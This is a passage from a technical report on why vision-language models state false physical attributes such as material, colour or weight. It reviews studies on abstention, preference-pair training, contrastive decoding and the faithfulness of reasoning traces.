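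The trained model still improved robot planning. A planner using its answers produced correct plans for 88.2% of 51 tasks, compared with 56.9% using the original InstructBLIP. To move the heaviest object, a robot only has to rank the objects by weight, and a guess based on appearance is often good enough for that. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their model's outputs do not correspond to real physical quantities, which a robot would need to decide whether something is too heavy to lift.

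### Three standards for an answer

"The box weighs about two kilograms" can be a fair estimate or a hallucination, depending on what the user asked for. If someone wants a rough guess before carrying the box upstairs, both sides understand that the answer is a guess based on the box's size and likely contents. In a description of what the photograph shows, the same sentence presents the weight as something the model observed, which makes it an unsupported claim.

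The strictest rule for describing physical properties is to state only what is visible. It is attractive for labelling data because anyone can check the answer against the picture. But it rules out many useful answers, such as replacing "a ceramic mug" with "a glossy white mug" even where the evidence for ceramic is strong. It would also be little use to a robot, which has to choose its grip before it touches an object and may drop or crush it if the force is wrong.

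A model could instead mark its answer as an estimate, as in "It probably weighs around two kilograms, judging by its size." The image can support this claim because it is about what is likely for a box like this one. But a model can add "probably" to every guess, and the reader then can't tell which guesses concern an unusual object. It is more informative to state the condition the estimate depends on, such as "about 15 g if it is empty, but over 350 g if it is full" for a soda can. A hedged claim is still wrong if the image contradicts it, as with "probably ceramic" for a mug that is visibly plastic.

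The third standard is to decline. A model that declines to state a weight avoids giving a false one, but models rarely do this unprompted. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) tested 11 VLMs on questions about natural photographs, half of which could not be answered from the photographs. The open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and the closed models 16.3%. When asked only whether each question was answerable, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%. However, they judged only 77.2% and 68.4% of the answerable questions to be answerable. He and Chen suspect that the usual training rewards answering whether or not the evidence is there.

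They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether to answer before writing its response. The share of correct decisions rose from 56.67% to 86.33%, but on TUBench, a test with different kinds of images and questions, it rose only from 53.27% to 56.84%. A model can also be right to decline but give a false explanation. With another method in the comparison, the model made the right decision 81.33% of the time, but only 26% of its responses contained a correct answer or a valid reason for declining.

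Giving strong models permission to decline works well. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) used simulated videos in which, for example, a wall hides the outcome of a collision. When told to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 83% of the undeterminable cases, up from 30%. Its accuracy on the answerable cases stayed at 72%, though it wrongly declined 4.2% of them, up from 1.5%. With the same instruction, the small Gemma 4 E4B wrongly declined 25.6% of the answerable cases, up from 2.8%. In a sample of failures from six models, between 87% and 99% involved an invented observation, so most of these answers started from a misperceived scene.

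Pramono and colleagues designed their score so that always declining and never declining both earn zero:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{correctly declined} - \text{wrongly declined})$$

The last two terms are the shares of undeterminable and answerable cases that the model declines to answer. *PhysVista* lacks this protection. One of its 180 questions on uncertainty asks whether the coefficient of friction between a hoop and someone's clothing is below 0.3, with the options "yes", "no" and "indeterminate". On these 180 questions, GPT-5.2 scored 76%, GPT-6 Sol 60% and Claude Opus 5.5 57%. But "indeterminate" is always the correct option for questions about uncertain outcomes, so a higher score may reflect either more accurate judgments about what a video can show or just a stronger tendency to choose that option.

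The standards can also be combined. For questions that ask about both a visible detail and a hidden one, *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) calls for a model to describe the visible part, say what it cannot determine, and give the visual reason. This seems the best default for physical attributes, with an estimate, labeled as such, added when the user wants one. It keeps the useful part of the answer and lets the reader see what the image does not show.

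### What this means for preference pairs

In the pair about the plastic mug, the image supports one answer and contradicts the other. An image of a closed box doesn't show whether the box is full or empty, so preferring "The box is full" to "The box is empty" marks one unsupported claim as better than another, even if someone opened the box and confirmed that it was full.

The DPO loss shows what a model would learn from such pairs. Suppose the training set contains many closed boxes that look identical, and a share $p$ of them are full. The pairs then prefer "full" with frequency $p$ and "empty" the rest of the time. Since the images are no help in telling the boxes apart, the loss is lowest when the difference between the two log-ratios is

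$$\rho(\text{full}) - \rho(\text{empty}) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 80% of the boxes are full and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of "full" against "empty" shift by a factor of about a million, as in the mug example. A model that began with even odds would then choose "full" almost every time and be wrong about one box in five. A short training run would stop well before that point but would still push the model in the same direction, teaching it a habit of saying "full" and making it more confident.

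For a hidden property, the chosen answer therefore has to be an admission that the image doesn't show it or an estimate marked as one. For every closed box in the set, "The box is closed, so the picture doesn't show whether it is full" is better than either definite answer. The rejected answer may be true, and it is worse only because it claims more than the image supports. Some researchers already train models to say so when a price or page count is not visible. If the user wants an estimate, the chosen answer can be "It probably weighs around two kilograms, judging by its size" and the rejected one "It weighs two kilograms."

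Preference pairs whose chosen answer admits that the image doesn't show a property need counterparts in which the property is visible. If the chosen answer to every question about a box's contents is such an admission, the model can lower the loss by declining to answer whenever the question contains the word "box". Adding a photograph of the same box with its lid off, paired with the chosen answer "The box is full", makes the right response depend on the image.

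## Why models state false attributes: language habits and weak visual signals

Most work on hallucination assumes that a model's language prior, its tendency to favour an answer based on wording alone, overrides what the image shows. A model might call a plastic mug ceramic despite good visual evidence of plastic, because most mugs in its training data are ceramic. The rival explanation is that the visual signal is weak or wrong by the time it affects the answer. The two explanations lead to different predictions and call for different remedies.

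| | Language prior overrides the image | Visual signal is weak or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where errors go | To the object's usual attribute | To look-alikes, usual or not |
| Without the image | The model already leans towards the wrong answer | It need not lean that way |
| Objects with no usual material | Few errors | Errors persist |
| Remedy | Weaken the habit, during writing or by training the language model | Improve the vision parts, or decline to answer |

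In practice they are hard to separate, because every answer depends on both. For a yes/no question $q$ about an image $I$, Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of "yes" into two terms:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid I,q)}{P(\text{no}\mid I,q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(I\mid \text{yes},q)}{P(I\mid \text{no},q)}}_{\text{visual evidence}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid q)}{P(\text{no}\mid q)}}_{\text{prior}}$$

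Suppose the question is "Is the mug ceramic?" and four mugs in five are. The prior term is then $\log 4$, or 1.39. If a plastic mug is twice as likely as a ceramic one to produce the photograph, the evidence term is −0.69 and the sum still favours "yes". If it is ten times as likely, the evidence term is −2.30 and the answer becomes "no". In the two-to-one case, even a perfect reasoner would call the mug ceramic. If the mug is in fact plastic, the error could be attributed equally well to a strong prior or a weak signal. The two explanations can be distinguished only when a model has strong evidence and still gives the usual answer, or when it gives a false answer that the wording doesn't favour.

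Text in the prompt can also mislead a model. *VTK-Bench* (2026) treats this as a separate cause because the resulting hallucination can look identical to one with a different cause.

### Familiar objects with unfamiliar features

The best support for the language-prior explanation comes from altered pictures of familiar things. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five strong models pictures such as a five-legged puma and a four-striped Adidas logo, and asked them to count the legs or stripes. All five had answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers would have been right for the normal object.

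Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders. It got the leg counts right 95% of the time, compared with 2% for the five models. The gap suggests that the models answer from habit despite a strong visual signal, but the comparison is inexact. All five models are closed, so the encoders must have come from other models. A classifier trained only for this task might also pick up editing traces unrelated to legs.

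A larger test, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It uses 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, with most of the counts kept small so that counting itself would be easy. People were right about 97.5% of the altered pictures. The 16 models tested averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures but 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the errors were the usual count. Models gave the usual count far more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%). A missing leg leaves less to see than an added one, so models seem to rely on the prior most often when the visual evidence is weak.

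Alzahrani and colleagues then replaced the object's name in the question with a more general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", and found almost no change. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. So the object's appearance in the image seems to trigger the habit, even when the question doesn't name the object. This makes "language prior" a slightly misleading label, and a test that removes the image may fail to detect the habit.

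*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 objects in impossible materials, such as a ceramic mug covered in fur. Material is closer than legs or stripes to what this report means by a physical attribute. Each model answered two yes/no questions about the normal picture and two about the altered one, and got credit only if all four answers were right. Six recent models scored between 28% (GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3) and 52% (Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). If errors were independent, those scores would mean 73% to 85% accuracy on each question. The researchers had kept only candidates that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong at first, so the scores don't show how common such errors are. But fur on a mug is hard to miss, so a weak visual signal is an unlikely explanation for many of the errors.

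*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar drop for GPT-5, from 78.3% on original images to 46.7% on altered ones. Most of the wrong answers again matched prior expectations.

However, the prior looks much weaker for colour. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects and asked three 7-billion-parameter models, "What color is this strawberry?" Accuracy was only 0.4 to 4.2 points lower for a blue strawberry than for a red one. The models had more trouble when shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are, often answering "blue".

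*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman et al., 2026) repeated the test on five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, and recolouring lowered scores by at most 7.3 points. Switching off a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, changed 68% to 96% of the answers about an object's usual colour but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those about the colour in the picture. These models seem to report the visible colour by default and to need these additional heads to recall the usual one. However, the analysis covers only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly, so it doesn't explain why models sometimes get colours wrong.

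These results seem to conflict with those from the abnormal pictures described earlier, on which GPT-5.4 often chose the usual attribute. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the gap. The earlier test offered the usual answer as an option and also covered materials, temperatures and states, whereas the strawberry question is open-ended and concerns one clearly visible object.

### Where the prior enters

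*NoLan* (2026), a study of object hallucination, looked for the language prior inside the model. It took questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly and found that the model's image encoder, used alone, could detect the objects. When the full model hallucinated, its output probabilities were also less than half as far from its text-only probabilities as when it didn't. *NoLan* takes this closeness as a sign that the prior dominates, but weak visual evidence would produce the same closeness, so only the encoder result favours the prior over a weak visual signal.

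*FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined LLaVA-1.5 layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and stores much of the model's factual knowledge. Attention pushed towards the correct answer even on questions the model got wrong. The feed-forward parts of layers 16 to 22 pushed towards the correct answer on questions the model got right and away from it on those it got wrong. The paper concludes that these feed-forward parts are the source of the language prior.

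Fifty questions, 10 of which the model answered wrongly, are limited evidence for that conclusion. The feed-forward layers also process visual information, so a push toward a wrong answer may not come from language. Weakening one of these layers raised accuracy on the hardest version of POPE from 85.1% to 85.2% on one image collection and lowered it slightly on the other two. The effect would probably be larger if these layers were the main cause.

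### Contrastive decoding

If a habit causes the error, it might be possible to measure the habit separately and subtract it. Contrastive decoding does this while the model writes, without any training. The model processes the question twice, once with the real image $I$ and once with an input $I^*$ altered to encourage hallucination. For each possible next token $y$, the method combines the two logits $z$, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

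$$z_{\text{cd}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\, z(y \mid I, q) - \alpha\, z(y \mid I^*, q)$$

Suppose a model gives "ceramic" a logit of 2.0 and "plastic" 1.5 when shown the real photograph. When the photograph is heavily distorted, the model relies on language habits and gives them 2.5 and 0.5. At the common setting $\alpha = 1$, the combined scores are 1.5 for "ceramic" and 2.5 for "plastic", so the model writes "plastic".

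Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) makes the distorted input by adding noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image unchanged and puts a misleading instruction before the question. Such methods also exclude every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, often a tenth, so that the subtraction can't promote implausible tokens.

*Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that visual contrastive decoding (VCD) corrected more answers than it made wrong on two yes/no tests. A few months later, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) showed that VCD mostly changed LLaVA-1.5's "no" answers to "yes". It attributed this problem to the assumption that language priors cause most object hallucinations.

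Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined how the subtraction changes individual answers. On 9,000 POPE questions, VCD pushed LLaVA-1.5 further towards "yes" on 96.5% of the questions it had wrongly answered "yes". The push was nearly as large as on the questions where "yes" was right. Adding the same constant to every question's score raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, which beat all three contrastive methods they tested. The constant contains no information about any image, so the contrastive methods seem to do little more than move the threshold between "yes" and "no".

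In captions, the apparent gain came from excluding improbable tokens. With random sampling, LLaVA-1.5 scored 57.4% on sentence-level CHAIR, where lower is better. It scored 57.2% with VCD, 50.0% when it always took the most probable token, and 51.4% when random noise of a similar size replaced VCD's correction.

There is less evidence for materials, and it is no more encouraging. VCD lowered Qwen 3.5's score on Lan and colleagues' impossible materials from 46% to 34%.

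The language-prior explanation could still be right even though contrastive decoding failed, because subtraction is a crude way to isolate a prior. Bendre and colleagues found that the model still detected much of the picture's content from the distorted input. Subtracting the output for that input therefore removes some of the visual evidence along with the prior.

### Real images against blank ones

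In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang tested the language-prior explanation directly on attributes. They asked questions about photographs with annotated attributes, such as "Is the jacket leather? Answer yes or no." Their main analysis uses 3,597 questions whose correct answer is "no", of which 1,690 concern colour, 1,448 material and 459 state. They put each question to three small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, for a total of 10,791 cases.

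Each model processed every question twice, with the real image and with a plain grey one. From the logits for "yes" and "no" they computed two margins:

$$m_{\text{image}} = z(\text{yes} \mid I, q) - z(\text{no} \mid I, q), \qquad m_{\text{blank}} = z(\text{yes} \mid \text{grey}, q) - z(\text{no} \mid \text{grey}, q)$$

They call the first margin the visual signal and the second the prior signal. Across the cases, the visual signal's rank correlation with hallucination was between 0.755 and 0.835, depending on the model. The prior signal's correlation was 0.177 for Qwen and 0.066 for the other two models. They conclude that the language prior does not drive attribute hallucination.

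The high correlation proves almost nothing, however. The model answers "yes" exactly when $m_{\text{image}}$ is positive, and on these questions every "yes" is a hallucination. Every hallucination therefore has a higher margin than every correct answer, whatever caused it. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, this perfect ordering fixes the rank correlation at

$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The study's false-positive rates imply that $p$ is 25.5% for Qwen, 26.0% for InternVL and 36.7% for LLaVA. With these values, the formula gives 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835, which are exactly the reported correlations. The correlations therefore depend only on how often each model was wrong, and would be the same if every error came from language. The "visual" margin also includes the prior, as the sum from Bayes' rule shows, so a high margin may come from either term.

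Another check has the same problem. Zhang, Zhan and Wang found 278 colour questions on which the model leaned towards "yes" with the grey image but "no" with the real one, and report that none led to a hallucination. None could have, by definition, because the questions were selected for a "no" leaning with the real image. These cases show that a real image can overturn a prior, but not how often it fails to.

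The low correlations for the grey image are more informative, because nothing in the definitions forces them to be low. They show that a model's leaning without the picture poorly predicts which questions it will get wrong. But the grey image captures only part of the prior. It contains no jacket, so a "no" may reflect the missing jacket. And if seeing a familiar object triggers the habit, as Alzahrani and colleagues found for counting, an image without the object can't trigger it. Zhang, Zhan and Wang obtained similar results with black, white and random-noise images, but those contain no jacket either. A silhouette of a jacket would be a better baseline, because it shows the object but hides its surface.

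### Colour and state: a prior that can be subtracted

The interventions in the same study are better evidence than its correlations. The simplest is a corrected decision rule, under which the model answers "yes" only if $m_{\text{image}} - \gamma\, m_{\text{blank}}$ is positive. The number $\gamma$ controls how much of the grey-image margin to subtract. The false-positive rates before and after were:

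| Model | Colour | State | Material |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8% → 22.2% | 25.9% → 18.9% | 15.7% → 15.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6% → 15.4% | 25.7% → 19.6% | 19.5% → 19.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2% → 29.8% | 32.5% → 32.5% | 25.8% → 18.6% |

The rule clearly reduced false colours, and it helped with states in two of the three models. Zhang, Zhan and Wang's explanation is that the visual signal for colour and state points in the right direction on average but by too small a margin, so the threshold for "yes" is in the wrong place. They present this as an alternative to the language-prior explanation.

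But the rule subtracts a prior. For a yes/no question, it is the contrastive-decoding formula divided by $1+\alpha$, with $\gamma = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$ and a grey image in place of the distorted one. Subtraction can turn a false "yes" into "no" only if the grey-image margin is positive, so the fall in Qwen's rate implies that the model already leaned towards "yes" without the picture for at least a third of its false colours. Across 49 colour words, those with a stronger leaning also had higher false-positive rates (correlation 0.42). The study's own results therefore support a role for the prior in colour errors.

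The correction also made the models deny more true colours, which the false-positive rate does not measure. The reported accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply that Qwen denied about 16% of true colours before the correction and 28% after it. InternVL and LLaVA went from about 16% and 17% to 33%. Accuracy still rose by one to three points, so the correction did more than make the models say "no" more often. Adding a constant to every question, as Bendre and colleagues did as a control, would show how much of that gain depends on measuring the prior.

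The study also compares this rule with VCD and ICD, but its tables are inconsistent. In one, VCD raises Qwen's false-positive rate on colour from 33.8% to 38.0%, and in another the rate stays at 33.8%. Both tables list a false-positive rate of 15.7% for material under VCD, although the accuracy and share of "yes" answers beside it imply about 21%. Contrastive decoding brings no meaningful improvement in any version of the results, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

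### Material: errors without a leaning in the wording

Subtracting the prior did not improve answers about material in Qwen or InternVL. In LLaVA it lowered false positives by 7.2 points but raised the rate of denying true materials by 7.1 points, as a stricter threshold would. The leaning towards "yes" on a grey image was also no stronger for words with high error rates (the correlation was 0.03).

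The strongest argument in the study concerns a few words, including "rubber", "paper" and "leather". With the grey image, all three models leaned towards "no" or were neutral on these words, but with a real photograph they often answered "yes". Something in the photograph must have caused the change, and subtracting a negative prior would push the models further towards "yes". This argument doesn't depend on the correlations, but it leaves open whether the photograph misled the model about the surface or triggered a language habit by showing a familiar object.

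Some of the apparent errors were label errors. Qwen was marked wrong for accepting "steel" in 45.5% of the questions about it, but the object was visibly metallic in 18 of those 20 cases. No longer counting them as errors lowers the rate to 4.5%. The same check did not change the rates for rubber (44.4%), paper (41.9%) or leather (26.0%), and lowered the rate for ceramic only from 32.5% to 27.5%. The check is lenient for steel, since not everything metallic is steel, but it shows that a word can have the highest error rate in a test mostly because of labeling errors.

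Zhang, Zhan and Wang next looked for the layers where the signal degrades. They applied Qwen's final output step to the intermediate result after each of its 36 layers to get a yes-minus-no margin at each one. For each word, they divided the size of the average margin by the margin's standard deviation across questions and called the result the signal-to-noise ratio. For the troublesome words, this ratio fell from about 35 near layer 17 to below 0.9 at the last layer, while for other words it stayed between about 2 and 4. The two groups separated between layers 28 and 36. They infer that the late layers degrade a visual signal present earlier.

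This ratio is a poor measure of visual information. If a layer gave every photograph almost the same margin, the standard deviation would be tiny and the ratio enormous, but the margins would contain no information about the material. A ratio of 35 may mean that the answer does not yet depend on the picture. At the last layer, the ratio has a correlation of −0.916 with the false-positive rate, largely because the two are mathematically related. If margins follow a bell curve centred on the "no" side, a ratio of 2 implies a false-positive rate of about 2%, and a ratio of 0.2 implies 42%.

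The researchers got firmer evidence by training a classifier on Qwen's internal vectors at layer 28, using the correct labels. It lowered the false-positive rate on material by 10.8 points but raised the share of true materials it denied by 5.6 points. Layer 28 therefore contains some information about material that the final answer doesn't use. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) describes a related gap, in which models compare visual details badly unless they can name them, even when their internal vectors retain the details. Neither language habits nor weak visual signals explain this neatly, because the visual information survives deep into the model but doesn't reach the answer, and no measured bias in the wording accounts for the loss.

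Other tests suggest that the visual signal itself carries less information. The materials test by Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues uses spheres and irregular blobs, which have no usual material, so habits about familiar objects can't cause the errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.0% and InternVL3.5-8B 56.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Both are larger relatives of models that Zhang, Zhan and Wang tested. The much newer Qwen3.8-27B came close to the human result, so the weakness may be largely limited to small and older models. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) argues more generally that language priors account for a growing share of hallucinations as image encoders improve.

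Stronger models still make mistakes about materials. In a laboratory test for *VLMaterial* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL named every object correctly but identified only 76%, 73% and 68% of the materials correctly. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 41 objects. One transparent plastic cup was identified as glass in all 100 trials. Either language habits or weak visual signals could explain this error, since many drinking vessels are glass and clear plastic looks like glass. Mistaking specially treated paper for plastic is harder to attribute to language habits.

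### Which repairs worked

If models state false attributes because the visual signal is weak, training only the language model should help little. Zhang, Zhan and Wang trained Qwen with DPO while keeping the image encoder frozen, and its false-positive rate on material rose by 2.0 to 2.1 points.

They attribute this to the frozen encoder, which receives no updates. But with their own classifier, they found usable information at layer 28, inside the language model, and training the language layers should in principle teach the model to use it. The choice of pairs or the length of training may also have mattered. A single result on a 3-billion-parameter model is not enough to rule out DPO with a frozen encoder.

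They had more success with low-rank adapters, the small trainable corrections described earlier. One was a shared adapter trained on hard negatives for several materials together. The other approach gave each of six troublesome words its own adapter in the vision part of the model. The false-positive rates for Qwen were:

| Material | Before | Shared adapter | One adapter per word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
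| Steel | 45.5% | 27.3% | 22.7% |
| Rubber | 44.4% | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| Paper | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Metal | 38.0% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| Ceramic | 32.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Leather | 26.0% | 34.0% | 14.0% |
| Mean | 38.1% | 31.1% | 23.9% |

The shared adapter improved results for five words but worsened them for leather, which the researchers attribute to interference between materials. The percentages are consistent with 18 (rubber) to 50 (leather and metal) questions per word, so the decline on leather is a difference of four answers. Separate adapters lowered the average further, although the shared adapter did better on metal and equally well on ceramic.

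The steel result should be given less weight. The separate adapter removed ten of Qwen's 20 false positives on steel, but the researchers' own check found that only two of the 20 were real errors. At least eight of those corrections must therefore have taught the model to agree with doubtful labels. Without steel, Qwen's average still falls from 36.6% to 24.1%. Separate adapters also lowered the average from 44.7% to 32.8% for InternVL and from 34.2% to 26.8% for LLaVA.

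Across all material questions, Qwen's false-positive rate fell only from 15.7% to 14.2%, because the six words make up a small part of the test. However, the reported figures imply that it still rejected about 29% of true materials, no more than before. The adapters therefore seem to have made the model better at telling true materials from false ones, whereas the colour correction had mostly made it more likely to answer "no". This is the study's best evidence that the errors came from the visual side, though changing the encoder could also compensate for a fault in a later part of the model.

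In another experiment, a single visual adapter for all materials ended up answering "no" to everything, which gave it a very low false-positive rate but made the model useless. Using a separate adapter for each word avoids this but is impractical for a model that has to describe anything in ordinary language.

Having the model decline to answer requires no training. When Qwen declined the 14.2% of questions about the words with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios, its false-positive rate on material fell from 15.7% to 10.2%. Declining the same share at random would have lowered the rate only to about 13.5%. A stricter setting lowered it to 4.8% but left nearly half of the questions unanswered.

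Before writing any preference pairs, developers can check which fault they have by training a small classifier to distinguish plastic mugs from ceramic ones using the image encoder's output, then testing it on new photographs. If the classifier fails, training on pairs that prefer "plastic" to "ceramic" will probably need to update the encoder too. If it succeeds but the model still calls plastic mugs ceramic, the language model isn't using visual evidence that the encoder supplies, and training only the language model on those pairs is more likely to work.

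## How fluent reasoning hides a visual error

A false attribute can do more harm when a model reasons from it. Suppose someone photographs a shelf and asks whether it will hold a 40 kg aquarium. The model answers, "The shelf is solid oak, so it will bear 40 kg." The photograph shows only an oak grain pattern, which chipboard with an oak veneer would also have, so the model guessed that the shelf was solid oak. It reasoned correctly from that guess, since a thick oak board on strong brackets can carry 40 kg.

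Many newer VLMs write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. If $x$ is the image and question, $c$ the trace and $a$ the answer, the probability of the whole response has two factors:

$$\pi(c, a \mid x) = \pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, c)$$

The second factor still depends on the image, but it also depends on the sentence about oak, which the model processes as input just like the user's question. Suppose the model gives "solid oak" a probability of 0.7 and "oak veneer" 0.3. It would approve the load with a probability of 0.95 after "solid oak" and 0.2 after "oak veneer". The overall probability of approval is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.73. Once the model has written "solid oak", that probability rises to 0.95, and the text shows no doubt about the material. Later sentences, such as advice on where to place the aquarium, depend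 on the same guess. A reader who checks the argument will find that the step from oak to 40 kg is sound and may not think to check the photograph again.

### What can be right about a reasoning trace

People often treat a good explanation as a single quality, but a trace can succeed in one respect and fail in another.

| Property | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | The conclusions follow from the premises | Read the text without the image |
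| Grounded | The image supports the premises | Compare each visual claim with the image |
| Decisive | The answer depended on the trace | Change the trace and see whether the answer changes |

The shelf answer is coherent but not grounded in the image. A model could also correctly report chipboard at a chipped corner and still approve the load. Its trace would then be grounded, but the observation would not have determined the answer.

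Scoring only the final answer does not reveal visual errors in the reasoning. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Journey Before Destination* that a model can reach a correct answer through false visual steps, or describe the image faithfully and still answer wrongly. They split each trace into perception steps and reasoning steps, and had other VLMs check the perception steps against the image. When a step failed the check, the model rewrote only that step. This lowered the share of unfaithful perception steps while accuracy stayed about the same, so accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement.

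A model can detect something and then describe it wrongly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tests this with pairs of images that differ in several places. On this benchmark, GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% on detecting differences but only 58.3% on the faithfulness of its reasoning. In some failures, the model ignored the relevant region and guessed. In others, it attended to the right region but wrote an explanation that conflicted with it.

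It is harder to establish whether a reasoning trace determined the model's answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) has a model explain first and answer in a separate turn, with the explanation still in its input. The explanation can therefore influence the answer, but the model may already be more likely to give one answer before it starts explaining.

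### The right law applied to the wrong scene

Mechanics problems make it easy to separate the reasoning from the visual premise. A lever balances when mass times distance from the pivot is equal on both sides, so a 200 g weight three marks left of the pivot balances a 300 g weight two marks right of it. If a model reads the first label as 250 g, it will compare 750 with 600 and conclude that the left side sinks. The answer is wrong even though the model applied the right law and did the arithmetic correctly.

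*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 122 multiple-choice questions about levers, centres of mass and inertia. Models often misread small mass labels or lever markers and then compared the turning forces incorrectly. Some compared the masses on the two sides without checking whether the objects were on the lever. GPT-5 did best on the lever questions, with 76%.

A video's appearance also seems to affect accuracy, even when the physics is the same. GPT-5 answered 70% of the centre-of-mass questions correctly for real videos but only 35% for matching simulated ones. Mak and colleagues suggest that closed models do better on real footage because it resembles their training images. Several open models showed little difference or did slightly better on the simulations.

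The error analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't show what share of mistakes came from misreading the scene. Mak and colleagues also describe traces that stop before the physics is complete, which better vision alone would not fix. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read the labels more reliably.

### Swapping the image while keeping the question

A phrase such as "the scan shows" in a trace does not prove that the scan determined the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested whether images determined the answers to 400 medical questions, 100 from each of four datasets. They asked every question with its own image, with a plain grey image, and with a random image from another question in the same dataset.

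They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no medical training. The other two had gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, one using medical questions in text only and the other using questions with images. The main measures were image sensitivity, which is the share of answers that changed when the image was swapped for another, and what the study calls the hallucinated visual reasoning rate (HVRR):

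$$\mathrm{HVRR} = P(\text{trace makes a new visual claim and } a_{\text{real}} = a_{\text{swapped}})$$

A visual claim counts as new if it adds something not in the question. The last two rows below pool the study's results for the four datasets.

| | No medical training | Text-only reinforcement learning | Image-text reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
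| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Responses with a new visual claim | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| HVRR | 38% | 40% | 43% |
| Unchanged answers, with a visual claim | 55% | 54% | 61% |
| Unchanged answers, without one | 44% | 39% | 58% |

The HVRR of 38% to 43% is a share of all responses, not the share of visual claims that were false. It counts responses with unchanged answers whether or not their visual claims were true. If two scans both show a normal liver, a model that examines each one properly will answer "yes" to "Is the liver normal?" both times, and any new visual claim in its trace would then count as hallucinated.

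In the last two rows, answers with a visual claim stayed the same after the swap at least as often as answers without one. Visual language in a trace therefore did not indicate that the answer depended on the image. The two groups contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that writing visual claims makes a model ignore the image.

A model can make a correct observation without changing its answer. Zafar and colleagues asked whether a liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray. The version trained on text alone noted that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, but it still described the liver's size and shape as normal and kept its answer. The version trained with images noted the same problem and did not call the liver normal.

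Training with images nevertheless reduced overall image sensitivity by 8.4 points, while raising accuracy by 2.3. The clearest evidence that this model learned to answer from the wording comes from PMC-VQA, its training dataset. Training raised accuracy there by seven points with the real images (from 50% to 57%) but by 19 points with grey ones (from 29% to 48%). A reward for the final answer is the same whether the model guesses correctly from the wording or reads the scan correctly. Some researchers therefore remove evidence from the image during reinforcement learning, so that the same answer no longer earns the reward.

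Lower sensitivity is not always a loss, however. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, image-text training lowered sensitivity from 43% to 29%, so the model changed fewer answers when the images were swapped, but the swap now reduced its accuracy by 17 points instead of nine. The study's most striking result is statistically weak. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, the model trained on text alone scored 65% with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

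### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing Through the Chain* that reasoning makes hallucination worse. On 300 photographs, they found that reasoning VLMs paid less attention to image tokens and more to text than the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL did. Two of the reasoning models also hallucinated more than Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER, which covers objects, attributes and relations. Part of the shift in attention may come from length alone, because a long reasoning trace adds many text tokens that compete with the image for attention.

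Fang and colleagues then sorted image descriptions by whether the reasoning trace mentioned an object that was not in the picture. Most final answers contained a hallucinated object when the trace did, compared with almost none when it did not. The rate after a false trace was also higher than for the model that did not reason. They conclude that errors in the trace mostly carry over to the answer, although some answers were correct despite a false trace.

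They call this a causal analysis, but they sorted finished responses and did not change the traces. A cluttered photograph could cause errors in both the trace and the answer without one error causing the other. A stronger test would replace "oak veneer" with "solid oak" in a correct trace, keep the photograph the same, and check whether the model then approves the 40 kg load.

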